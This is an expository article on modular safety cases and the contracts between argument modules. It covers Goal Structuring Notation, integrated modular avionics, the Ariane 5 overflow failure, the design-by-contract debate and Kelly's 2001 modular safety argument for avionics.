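# Modular safety arguments and the contracts between their modules, from avionics to frontier AI

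## What safety cases, argument modules and contracts are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one for a nuclear plant, a railway or the software in an aircraft, and a regulator or other authority examines it before the system goes into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. A modular safety case splits the argument into modules that different people can write, review and replace separately. Contracts between the modules record what each one assumes and guarantees.

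The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has nearly the same definition, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A case for a pump in a waterworks therefore doesn't show that the same pump is safe in an oil refinery, even if every test result in it is correct. The definition also covers the system's whole life, so engineers have to keep the case accurate as the system changes.

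### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Safety cases can be long, and in continuous prose a reader easily loses track of which result supports which claim. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Its reference document is now the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning step from a claim to the claims beneath it, and a circle holds a solution, a reference to an item of evidence. A separate box holds context, which gives the scope, definitions and conditions that bound a claim.

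One of the standard's illustrations concerns fuel control software and two hazards, fuel exhaustion and fuel starvation. A very small argument about such software in an aircraft might contain the following:

- Top goal: the fuel control software is acceptably safe.
- Strategy: argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- Context of the strategy: the hazard list for this aircraft, with two entries, fuel exhaustion (the tanks run dry) and fuel starvation (fuel remains but does not reach the engine).
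- First sub-goal: the engineers have acceptably managed the software's contribution to fuel exhaustion.
- Second sub-goal: they have done the same for fuel starvation.
- Evidence for the first sub-goal: a fault tree, that is, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to fuel exhaustion.

The arrows in the diagram mean that the two sub-goals together are enough to establish the top goal. The sub-goal about fuel starvation has no evidence yet. GSN marks such a claim with a hollow diamond, and the top goal is unproven until someone supplies the support. Arrows may not form a loop, because a claim could then support itself.

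Context applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, so the author doesn't have to repeat it further down, and nothing further down may contradict it. In the example, both sub-goals depend on the hazard list without mentioning it. If the list omits a third hazard, both sub-goals can be true and the top goal false, yet the diagram would look the same. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true.

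### Why one undivided case is costly to change

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the processor that runs the fuel software. The fault tree may have relied on the old processor's timing, the tests for fuel starvation may have been run on the old hardware, and the hazard list may need a new entry. In an undivided case, any claim can rest on a definition, test result or assumption anywhere else in the document, and no boundary shows where the dependence ends. The engineers therefore have to go through the whole case before they can show that any part of it is unaffected, and the authority that approved the case has the same problem.

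Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* lists design changes, new safety evidence and new regulations as such challenges. Somebody must assess how each one affects the original argument, and the paper reports that many safety engineers find this difficult. Part of the difficulty comes from the traditional approach to certification, which, according to Kelly's *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), relies heavily on designers having fixed the system as a complete entity, with one bespoke safety case. This approach suits a system that stays as delivered but is a poor fit for one with exchangeable parts. *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, by Bates, Bate and colleagues, argues that an undivided case loses the benefit of a modular design, because engineers can exchange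 a component quickly but still have to reopen the whole argument.

### From one computer per function to a shared computer

Aircraft makers ran into this problem when they changed how they built avionics, the electronic systems on board. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) describes the older arrangement, called federated. Each function, such as the autopilot, flight management or yaw damping (which steadies the aircraft's nose against swinging from side to side), has its own computer and software and interacts little with the others. This is expensive, because every function needs its own hardware and backups, and it limits what the functions can do together. But the separation creates what Rushby calls "natural barriers" to the spread of faults, and engineers can develop the certification argument for each system more or less independently.

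In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share processors, memory and networks. Sharing saves hardware, but it also means that a fault in a minor function can affect an unrelated critical one. A faulty program may overwrite another program's memory, take processor time that the other needs, or flood the network between them. A fault could hardly spread this way in the federated design, because the two functions had no hardware in common.

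Designers try to restore the lost barriers with partitioning, a set of mechanisms that stop one application from disturbing another through shared resources. These mechanisms have to sit outside the applications because, as Rushby points out, nobody can rely on failed software to leave other applications' data alone.

IMA also multiplies the number of configurations that need a safety argument, because an operator can rearrange functions over the aircraft's life. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, considers and rejects two ways to handle this with an undivided safety case. Engineers could justify every possible arrangement in advance, but this is prohibitively expensive with more than a few processors and functions. (If any of ten functions can run on any of five processors, there are 5¹⁰ allocations, nearly ten million.) Or they could justify only one arrangement and write a completely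 new safety case whenever it changes, but this gives up the flexibility that made IMA attractive.

His alternative is to divide the argument roughly as the designers divided the system. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that this works only if the designers have already built properties such as independence into the architecture. Dividing the argument does not stop the system's functions from interfering with each other.

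### Modules, assumptions and guarantees

An argument module is a part of a safety case with its own claims, evidence and context, and a declared interface to the other parts. The interface lists the claims that other modules may rely on and those that need support from outside the module. In an integrated modular avionics (IMA) system, one module might contain the argument that partitioning works, and each application's module would then cite that claim instead of repeating the argument.

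Kelly gives two reasons for dividing a safety case into modules. Separate teams can work at the same time, and a change can stay inside one module. A team can replace its module's evidence or whole argument, and the rest of the safety case still holds as long as the module keeps providing what the others rely on. British railways have long used a similar arrangement. Operators of tracks, trains and stations each submit their own safety case, and a station's case inevitably includes assumptions about the trains that stop there.

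This relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists use to prove properties of programs one component at a time. For example, a laptop's power adaptor may be labelled with an input of 100 to 240 volts and an output of 20 volts at up to 3 amps. The input range and the limit on the current the laptop draws are assumptions about the adaptor's surroundings. The maker guarantees the 20-volt output only while both assumptions hold, so if the adaptor burns out on a 400-volt supply, the maker hasn't breached the guarantee.

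A socket that supplies 230 volts meets the adaptor's assumption, and the adaptor's output meets the laptop's. Both can be checked without opening the adaptor. The supply can vary less than the adaptor's label allows, but not more. An owner can also switch to an adaptor with quite different circuitry without rechecking the socket or the laptop, as long as the new adaptor accepts at least the same range of inputs and delivers the same output. Modular safety cases aim to make modules replaceable in the same way, by matching claims instead of voltages.

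### Contracts between components and contracts between arguments

Engineers use "contract" both for agreements between components and for agreements between arguments about components. The distinction matters because one can fail without the other.

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component's surroundings must do and what the component then does. Bates and colleagues write theirs as pre-conditions, which must be true before one piece of software calls an operation in another, and post-conditions, which must be true by the time the operation ends. They consider function, timing and values. Their example is a stores management system, the software that selects, releases and jettisons the missiles and fuel tanks an aircraft carries. A pre-condition for releasing a missile might be that the aircraft's weight is not on its wheels.

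A safety case contract records which claims offered by one argument module meet which claims needed by another, and why the two modules' contexts are compatible. For the missile, it might record that the sensor module's claim about the wheel sensor's reliability supports the claim that no missile leaves an aircraft that is on the ground.

SCSC gives an example of how such a contract fails. One module needs a property to hold seven days a week. Another claims that the property holds, but its context restricts the claim to operations from Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid even if the evidence for Monday to Friday is excellent. A less visible mismatch arises when engineers run tests on a processor of a different speed from the one in the finished system. The component may well meet its deadline in service, but the argument no longer supports that claim. Conversely, two modules can match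 on paper while the delivered component breaks its own contract.

In practice one sort of contract often leads to the other. *Contract Based Justification for COTS Component* deals with commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, which a buyer did not design and cannot easily inspect. The buyer first writes down the application's safety requirements for the part. These requirements form a contract, which becomes the basis of a safety case module for the part. Engineers then match the module's claims to the requirements of the whole system's safety case.

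The same need arises in defence procurement, because several contractors may supply systems that have to work together. The Ministry of Defence expects each contractor to document its assumptions at the interfaces, such as the strongest electromagnetic field or the longest delay in incoming data. A contractor can then state which properties it can assure, given what it may legitimately assume about its neighbours. The guidance says the scheme "will not be infallible", since contractors can only partly foresee how others will use what they supply.

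### What the modules leave out

Modular safety arguments depend on knowing what else must hold for two modules that are each sound alone to be sound in combination. Their claims must match and their contexts must be compatible, but that may not be enough, because Kelly insists that safety is not a "sum of parts" property. He warns that an objective can be left out of both modules when each of two teams assumes the other is dealing with it. He also wants at least one part of the case to address the interactions between the rest.

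An interaction between components can be hard to find if it happens only through something they share. For example, a heater and a kettle that each draw 8 amps might be plugged into an extension lead rated for 10 amps. Each appliance receives the voltage its maker assumed, and each is safe on the lead alone. Both labels are correct, but nobody has checked the combined load, and the lead overheats when the two appliances together draw 16 amps.

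Rushby gives a harder example from Concorde. The normal interfaces between its tyres and the rest of the aircraft were mechanical, where the wheels met the runway, and thermal, because hot tyres gave off heat after the undercarriage retracted. An engineer could have specified both completely and still missed the hazard that a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Studying the tyre alone would not show whether it posed this hazard, because that depends on the aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible and limits his own proposal to software functions on a shared computer, where partitioning can block interactions outside the specified interfaces.

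Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. It raises the same question because one trained model serves many uses, and changing it for one use can alter its behaviour in the others. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, because they argue that the stages of development are too interrelated to judge separately.

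## Ariane 5: a reused component with an unchecked assumption

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, broke up and exploded. The component at fault had flown on Ariane 4, the previous model, without any such failure. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board set up by the European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES, found that the component had behaved as its specification required. But the component's software worked only within a limit that the specification did not mention, and Ariane 5 flew outside that limit.

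### From an overflow to a wrong steering command

The component was the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude (the direction it points in) and its movement. It sends these data to the on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the nozzles of the engine and boosters. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the computer would switch to the other if the active one failed.

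Part of the unit's software aligns it before launch by working out which way is down and where north is. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. The Ariane 4 engineers nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which on that rocket happened nine seconds before launch. That way, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, they could restart it without a normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept the software as it was. The board presumed that nobody had wanted to change something that worked.

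On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before the ignition command, and the rocket lifted off about 7 seconds after the command. The alignment software was therefore due to run through the first 40 seconds of flight and to stop 47 seconds after the command. It failed about ten seconds short of that:

1. The software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value rose much higher than anyone had expected.
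2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion raised an exception, the software's signal that an operation has failed.
3. For any exception, the specification required the unit to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit did this 36.7 seconds after the ignition command.
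4. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The on-board computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped.
5. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The on-board computer treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At about 39 seconds the air loads tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

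A second unit protects against random hardware faults because they are unlikely to strike both units at once, but it gave no protection here because both units ran the same software on the same flight. The Lions report traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule shut down two units with working hardware that could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

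### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of causing an overflow or similar error. They did not want to protect every conversion because they had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. They protected four of the variables and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

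The conclusion was true for Ariane 4, because horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of its flight. But the size of such a margin depends on the rocket's trajectory. Suppose, with invented figures, that the value peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. If it grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is over the limit.

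The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables. The source code did not refer to any justification for leaving them unprotected. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the volume of documentation effectively hid it from outside reviewers.

### How the tests missed it

The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, mainly because the unit's specification did not include the trajectory.

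Later, engineers simulated complete flights at a ground facility, with many real items of equipment connected. They had planned to include the real inertial units and feed them simulated signals, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They gave four reasons:

- The units counted as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test electronics could not reproduce the signals precisely enough.
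- Only a model could simulate the ways in which a unit might fail.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. A system test also has to show that the whole system works in its particular application, and less precise signals would have been acceptable for that. The flight simulations ran without the unit, and the equipment tests did not include the trajectory. Instead of testing the two together, the engineers relied on the unit's own qualification and its record on Ariane 4.

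### The missing contract

Written as an assume-guarantee contract, the unit's hidden limit might look like this:

- Assumption: for 50 seconds after flight mode begins, the launcher's motion keeps horizontal bias within the range of a 16-bit signed integer.
- Guarantee: the unit sends correct attitude and movement data to the on-board computer.

A useful contract would also record that if the assumption fails, the active unit and its backup both shut down. A reader could then see that the backup would not protect against this failure.

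To check the unit at integration, engineers calculate the horizontal bias at every moment of the planned Ariane 5 trajectory until the alignment software stops, and compare the highest value with the limit. This requires the trajectory from the launcher's designers and the limit from the unit's designers. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, which also did not state the restrictions that followed from the way the software was written. Lions argues that stating such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with the trajectory.

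A test could have exposed the same mismatch without a written contract. Engineers could have mounted the unit on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and injected artificial accelerometer signals that matched the predicted flight. The board was confident this would have revealed the fault. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software in a simulation with trajectory data from the flight.

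The data link also needed a contract. The on-board computer treated whatever arrived in the place for flight data as flight data, but that assumption did not hold for a unit that had shut down.

### Would design by contract have saved the rocket?

Design by contract is a way of programming in which each routine carries explicit preconditions and postconditions. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) used the accident to argue for it in *Design by Contract*, describing the loss as a failure to specify a reused module. Eiffel, a programming language for which Meyer's company sold tools, has such conditions built in. In Eiffel, the conversion routine would have carried a precondition that horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum, which Jézéquel and Meyer thought would "probably" have prevented the crash.

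They described three ways it could have helped. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the precondition. The checks could also have stayed on in flight, although they conceded that limited computing power would probably have ruled this out. They put most weight on the third way, a review in which a team compared every use of the routine with its precondition. They thought any competent team would have noticed that Ariane 5 violated it.

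Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, disagreed. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, argues that such a review would have worked only if five things had all gone right:

- The programmer wrote down the right condition, although the team thought an overflow improbable.
- The reviewers understood the launcher as a whole, which was a different company's responsibility.
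- They read the code and not just the accompanying documents.
- They gave this condition enough attention, among many others, to work out what values horizontal bias could take.
- They had the Ariane 5 flight profile, which the partners had deliberately left out of the unit's specification.

Even writing the condition is harder than it looks. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer propose has an upper limit only, but a value below −32,768 would overflow as well. The correct maximum also depends on how the software scales the number. If each step of the integer stood for 0.5 units of horizontal bias, the true limit would be 16,383.5, and a programmer who entered 32,767 would let through values that overflow. (Garlington also complains that the proposed routine starts from an integer, when the real one started from a floating-point number. This is true of the web version by Jézéquel and Meyer,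 but the printed article has a floating-point number.)

Automatic checks would also have helped little without the right test. In a first draft of the critique, Garlington points out that a test with Ariane 4 flight data would have satisfied the precondition. A full system test with Ariane 5 data would have shown both units shutting down, whether or not the code contained a precondition. The software did detect the overflow in flight, but the response that the specification required caused the damage. A precondition does not specify how a rocket should respond when it is violated.

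The two sides then moved somewhat closer. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, agreed that the accident showed why interfaces need complete requirements, but found the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". On the web page where he collected comments from Dewar and others, Jézéquel wrote that design by contract is neither sufficient nor necessary, but that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. His co-author Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, still maintained that standard Eiffel practice would most likely have caught the problem by inspection alone. David Gillon, another participant in that thread, replied that the project had reused a complete unit, not a software routine, and had assumed that its Ariane 4 requirements still applied. Engineers who believe that a contract hasn't changed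 may see no reason to check it again.

Garlington's first condition seems the weakest of the five, because the engineers had already identified this conversion as one of seven at risk and so knew what to write down. The missing flight profile is much harder for Jézéquel and Meyer to answer, because reviewers can't check a precondition against a trajectory they don't have. Still, a stated limit would have given the launcher's designers a number to compare with their trajectory, and the board thought such a statement would have helped. So a contract would have improved the odds, but "probably yes" is stronger than the evidence supports.

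Ladkin (1998) accepts most of Garlington's criticism, but his conclusion is closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's. He classifies the fault as a requirements error and sympathizes with the view that the programming language was not the most important factor, but he still holds the language partly to blame. He argues that programmers should document their assumptions about the range of data, and that a language that made them write an explicit "No Handler" would have brought the unprotected conversion to the attention of the safety case's examiners. He thinks projects should use such a language or its equivalent, and that Ada is not one. He adds that the examiners could still overlook the entry.

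### What evidence can move with a component

Engineers who reuse a component need a record of its limits, but they would also like to reuse the evidence that it is safe, since producing and checking this evidence costs far more than writing the software. Graydon and Bate (2014), in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, examine how far contracts can make this possible and find that much of the review, analysis and test evidence holds for only one system.

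One reason is that people reuse source code, but a processor runs object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. A different compiler or processor can change the object code, how much memory it needs and how long it takes to run. It can also introduce an error that isn't in the source code, and tests on the old system don't rule this out.

Hazards also depend on the system in which a component is used. Graydon and Bate give the example of software that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. The software cannot hurt anyone by itself because it has no mass or energy. But a wrong reading may lead a driver to run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when the engine loses power. The developer of a general-purpose component can only guess which of its properties will contribute to hazards like this.

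The worked example is the part of that software that turns a sensor reading into a percentage. It subtracts the reading for an empty tank, divides by the difference between the full and empty readings, multiplies by 100 and rounds down. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 100 becomes 100. If an empty tank reads 200 and a full one reads 1,000, a reading of 600 gives 50%. A reading of 1,100 gives 100%, so a contract of this kind also specifies the response to an out-of-range input.

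The contract assumes certain things about the platform, such as a float-type fuel sensor and a single processor, and guarantees that the output follows the formula. The developers write separate contracts for the test plan, the execution time and the memory. Suppose an engineer now moves the unchanged source code to a new model of microcontroller:

| Guarantee | Basis for it | After the move |
|---|---|---|
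| The output follows the formula | Unit tests | Engineers must run the tests again |
| The test plan covers two named requirements | Inspection of the plan | The inspection still counts |
| The calculation takes at most 1 millisecond | A figure for one processor, clock speed and compiler setting | The figure is a rough guide, and engineers need new timing evidence |
| The program code takes at most 4 KiB of memory | Experience with a finished product | Engineers must measure the new program |

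A new fuel tank can make existing tests inadequate even if the microcontroller stays the same. If the first tank reads 200 when empty, tests at 199, 200 and 201 check the software around that boundary. The same tests miss the boundary for a second tank that reads 300 when empty. Graydon and Bate therefore treat the choice of boundary values in a test plan as specific to the application.

They suggest splitting the component's argument into two modules. One holds what an assessor can check once for all systems, such as the inspection of the test plan. The other is a template for the claims about behaviour, with gaps where the engineers of each new system insert their own test results. Each contract would also have a confidence field, which gives the quality of the evidence behind the guarantee, and a status field, which shows whether the guarantee is settled or may still change. The execution-time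 contract in the table has the confidence "informative only", so it can help an engineer choose a component but should not support a safety claim. They find that no existing measure of confidence suits every kind of reuse, so the problem of how to state confidence in general remains unsolved.

On Ariane, such a template might have treated the unit's record on Ariane 4 as evidence for that rocket alone and left a gap for Ariane 5. This would have helped only if somebody had realised that the trajectory mattered and made a gap for it. Graydon and Bate cite the Ariane inquiry to show that unrecorded assumptions have caused accidents. False assumptions of isolation later did the same in AI tests. Graydon and Bate argue that neither formal analysis nor careful listing is guaranteed to find every assumption, and they reject methods that treat the list as complete. They want engineers to look for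 violations of unstated assumptions and repeat the safety analysis each time they install a component in a new system. Kelly's rule that a module must expose all its context has the same limit, because its writers can expose only the context they have noticed.

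## Kelly's 2001 modular safety argument for integrated avionics

The rule that a module must expose its context comes from Kelly's May 2001 report, which also specifies how to join two modules and record the join. The report then divides an existing safety argument for IMA into modules and estimates how far various changes would spread through them. The work is a paper design and is not based on any particular aircraft.

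### What a module's interface lists

The interface of an argument module has seven items:

1. Public goals, the claims that the module addresses.
2. Evidence presented in the module.
3. Context defined in the module.
4. Goals requiring support, which some other module will have to establish.
5. Away goals, claims that another, named module argues for.
6. Away solutions, evidence that another, named module holds.
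7. Away context, definitions and conditions that another, named module holds.

Kelly compares this with a form of assume-guarantee reasoning that the computer scientist Cliff Jones described for parallel programs in 1983. The public goals are the guarantees. Items 4 to 7 are the assumptions, because the argument for the public goals is incomplete until other modules supply those items. The module's own evidence and context are neither guarantees nor assumptions, but the other modules must not contradict them.

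Module authors use an away goal when they know which module will supply the argument for a claim, and a goal requiring support when they don't. Suppose a software argument depends on reliable input sensors and a working hardware interlock. No module covers the sensors yet, so the claim about them is a goal requiring support. The hardware module already argues that the interlock works, so the software module cites that claim as an away goal.

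Kelly calls the interface a "grey box". Intermediate claims may stay private, but the interface must list all the evidence and context at any depth of the argument, including every assumption and justification. He cites Ariane 5 as an example of what can happen when these are left out. A team that swaps one test report for another has therefore changed item 2, and someone has to check the new report against the other modules' evidence, even if every public goal stays the same.

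### Away goals in the TopLevelArg example

Kelly's example is a module called TopLevelArg, with the public goal that "System X" is acceptably safe. The strategy is to argue over the system's three safety-related functions one at a time, and the example shows three ways to do this:

- For function A, the author refers to a whole module, FnAArg. A reader learns that the support is somewhere in that module.
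- For function B, the author uses an away goal, which points to one particular claim in the module FnBArg.
- For function C, there is no argument yet, and a hollow diamond marks the gap.

Arguing safety one function at a time makes sense only if the functions do not interfere with each other. If function A can corrupt function B's data, the system may be dangerous even if each function is safe alone. The claim that all functions are independent appears in TopLevelArg as an away goal, and the argument for it is in a fourth module, IndependenceArg. The away goal is attached to the strategy as context because the strategy is valid only if the claim is true. The older notation allowed only a justification here, which is a short note with no pointer to a supporting argument.

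The interface of TopLevelArg then looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public goals | System X is acceptably safe |
| Evidence | None |
| Context | The list of System X's safety-related functions |
| Goals requiring support | Function C is acceptably safe |
| Away goals | All functions are independent (IndependenceArg); function A is acceptably safe (FnAArg); function B is acceptably safe (FnBArg) |
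| Away solutions | None |
| Away context | None |

Away context and away solutions let a module refer to definitions and evidence held in another module. A separate example in the report has an away context called IdentHazards and an away solution called OpEvidence. Such references let several modules use one list of hazards or one set of operating records. If each module had its own copy, a team might update one and forget the others.

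### Joining two modules

Engineers join modules in three steps:

1. They match goals. They compare the goals requiring support in each module with the public goals of the other.
2. They check consistency. If they have found a match, they compare the two modules' context and evidence.
3. They resolve references. For every away goal, away solution or away context that one module takes from the other, they confirm that the item exists there.

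A match can be partial, so several modules may together support one goal. Two modules can also support each other, as long as the support concerns separate legs of the argument.

Engineers join three modules by joining two and then joining the result to the third. Kelly holds that the order does not matter, but the joined pair has to keep the context of both its parts. Suppose three applications each need 40% of a processor. Any two of them fit, so checking each pair separately would not reveal a problem. Adding the third application's 40% to the joined pair's 80% gives 120%, which reveals the overload.

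Sometimes two goals do not match because they come from different standards. In one of Kelly's examples, the top-level argument requires an integrity level from a British defence standard for software, while the supplier's evidence supports an assurance level from civil aviation guidance. He puts a third module between them to argue from the civil claim to the military one. This module breaks both levels down into specific requirements, such as those for testing or coding standards, and relates one set to the other. Later safety cases could reuse it.

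Read literally, the three steps do not check the context of away goals. TopLevelArg depends on IndependenceArg only through an away goal, so the engineers find no match in step 1 and skip step 2, which applies only after a match. In step 3 they confirm that the independence claim exists, but not that its context is suitable. For example, IndependenceArg might establish independence only in normal operation, while TopLevelArg also covers start-up. Kelly's contract requires consistent context among all the modules it covers, so he presumably meant the context check to include away goals.

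### Why the consistency check is hard

Kelly describes the consistency check as "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy", because evidence and context come in many forms. One module may contain a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each component can fail and with what effect. Another may contain a fault tree, which works down from a failure of the whole system. A valve that sticks could appear in both, but the two analysts may have made different assumptions about it, and may even have given it different names.

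Evidence in one module can also conflict with context in another. Suppose a calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of two channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 flights, to get a joint failure rate of once in a million flights. This assumes that the channels fail independently, but a system model in another module may show that they share a power supply. If the supply fails once in 10,000 flights, both channels fail together about a hundred times as often as calculated. The independence assumption is implicit in the multiplication, so the module's stated context may not include it.

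System models can also be inconsistent with each other. A model of the software's internal states almost always includes the outside events that trigger changes of state, and the system-level argument describes those events separately. Kelly regards comparing safety analyses, and comparing models in different notations, as substantial problems in their own right.

Kelly also treats consistency as symmetric, so that if module A is consistent with module B, then B is consistent with A. This is right for contradictions but not for support. In SCSC's example, the Monday-to-Friday claim could not support the all-week goal, although an all-week claim could support a Monday-to-Friday goal. A symmetric test gives the same answer in both cases, so engineers also have to check whether the supporting module's context covers everything the goal needs.

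### The contract table

Once the modules fit, engineers record the result in a contract. Kelly gives a blank table with four parts. For TopLevelArg and an invented module FnCArg, which fills the gap for function C, it might read:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant modules | TopLevelArg, FnCArg, IndependenceArg |
| Goals matched | TopLevelArg requires the claim that function C is acceptably safe; FnCArg has this claim as a public goal |
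| Context and evidence held to be consistent | The list of functions in TopLevelArg; the operating conditions and test results in FnCArg; the system model in IndependenceArg |
| References resolved | The claim that all functions are independent, cited in TopLevelArg and argued in IndependenceArg |

If a team later rewrites FnCArg, it compares the new version with this table. TopLevelArg can stay unchanged if the new version still has the matched goal and its new context and evidence are consistent with the rest.

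The table has no place for the engineers' reasons for judging the context consistent, so anyone who doubts the judgement has to repeat the check. Engineers later wrote contracts as GSN modules, which can contain an argument. The table also does not record how strong the evidence for a matched goal is. *Contract Based Justification for COTS Component* later matched levels of assurance as well as claims. The current GSN standard has sections on both interfaces and contracts, but drawing software does not always support them. *Standard support*, part of the documentation for the drawing tool gsn2x, lists both as unsupported.

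### The avionics architecture

C. H. Pygott, of the British defence research agency DERA, had written a template safety argument for avionic systems, including systems that can move a program to another processor after a fault. Kelly divided it into modules. With two applications on the platform there are 14:

| Modules | Subject | Depends on the configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| TopLevelArg (not the module in the earlier example) | Safety of the platform in every possible configuration | No |
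| ConfigurationRulesArg | Rules on which combinations of applications the platform may run | No |
| HardwareArg, CompilationArg | Correct execution of the software, and its correct translation into machine code | No |
| ResourcingArg | Enough processor time, memory and communication for every application | No |
| NonInterfArg | Absence of unintended interactions between applications | No |
| InteractionIntArg | Integrity of the mechanism for intended interactions | No |
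| PlatFaultMgtArg, ModeChangeArg | Handling of faults, and moves of applications between processors | No |
| TransientArg | Start-up and shut-down | No |
| ApplnAArg, ApplnBArg | Safety of each application | Yes |
| ApplnInteractionArg | Interactions between these particular applications | Yes |
| SpecificConfigArg | Safety of this particular configuration | Yes |

Kelly says engineers would "ideally" establish ten of the modules once for all configurations and revise only the other four when the applications change. (His table lists ApplnAArg in both groups, apparently by mistake, since his text calls it configuration-dependent.) He allows for exceptions, since a particular choice of hardware needs a supplementary module and an application with its own start-up behaviour may need one too.

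Kelly bases the division on a distinction, taken from a European railway standard, between interactions that the designers intend and those they do not. One application overwriting another's memory is an unintended interaction. So is a failed processor "babbling", or flooding a shared data bus, even though the designers intended the connection.

Intended interactions depend on which applications are present, so only part of the argument about them can be general. For example, if application A sends a value to application B over the bus, A may send the wrong value or the bus may corrupt the right one. Engineers have to consider A's possible mistake again for each configuration, but they can argue for the integrity of the bus once, in InteractionIntArg.

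NonInterfArg addresses unintended interactions by citing features of the platform. For memory corruption, it can cite a memory management unit, hardware that keeps each program to its own area. For processor time, Kelly suggests citing a scheduler that ranks programs by priority. This stops a less important program from delaying a more important one, but it needs more support than he gives it, because a high-priority program stuck in a loop can still keep all those below it from running unless the scheduler cuts it off. Pygott's template is stricter and requires that nothing one application does, even because of a fault, can make another violate its safety properties. He also asks what happens if a hardware fault sends one program into another's separate area of memory.

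The other modules depend heavily on NonInterfArg. If its claim is false, every application's argument has a false premise, however carefully each team did its own work.

Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, add a module on timing and show how a design choice can create or remove a dependence. Their example is a control loop with a monitor that watches for errors. If the monitor relies on health reports from the component doing the calculations, it can be simple, but a failing component may report that it is healthy. A monitor that observes the component's inputs and outputs instead is better protected against such a failure, but it is more complex and more likely to be affected by changes to the component. Whoever writes the monitor's contract has to know which design the engineers chose.

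### How far a change spreads

Kelly borrows a method from software design to compare ways of dividing a safety case. Engineers imagine plausible changes to a system and check which modules each change would affect. He demonstrates the method on a case with four modules: one for the whole system, one each for applications A and B, and one for the interactions between them.

- **Local change.** Engineers rewrite application A, which still meets all its obligations to the other modules. Only its own module needs revision.
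- **Non-local change.** The rewritten application A interacts with B in a new way. Engineers revise A's module and the interaction module. B's module can stay as it is if the interaction module still supports the same assurances about A.
- **Architectural change.** Engineers alter how the system manages memory, so applications can disturb each other in new ways. They have to revise the interaction module, and its guarantees to both applications may change too. The claim about interactions in the system module may also need revision, so the change can reach all four modules.

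For the avionics architecture he gives these estimates:

| Change | Modules that engineers write or revise | Modules unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Application A modified | ApplnAArg | 13, if the interface of ApplnAArg holds |
| Application C added | A new ApplnCArg; SpecificConfigArg and ApplnInteractionArg | 12, if the interface of ApplnInteractionArg holds |
| New type of hardware | HardwareArg and others that deal with hardware, such as InteractionIntArg | The rest, if the new hardware supports the same guarantees (no number given) |

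These figures are projections based on a design, and nobody made the changes and measured the work. They also count modules regardless of size, so revising one module could take longer than revising 13 others would have. Much of the effort may go into checking the conditions in the right-hand column, because engineers have to show that an interface still holds before they can leave the modules behind it unchanged.

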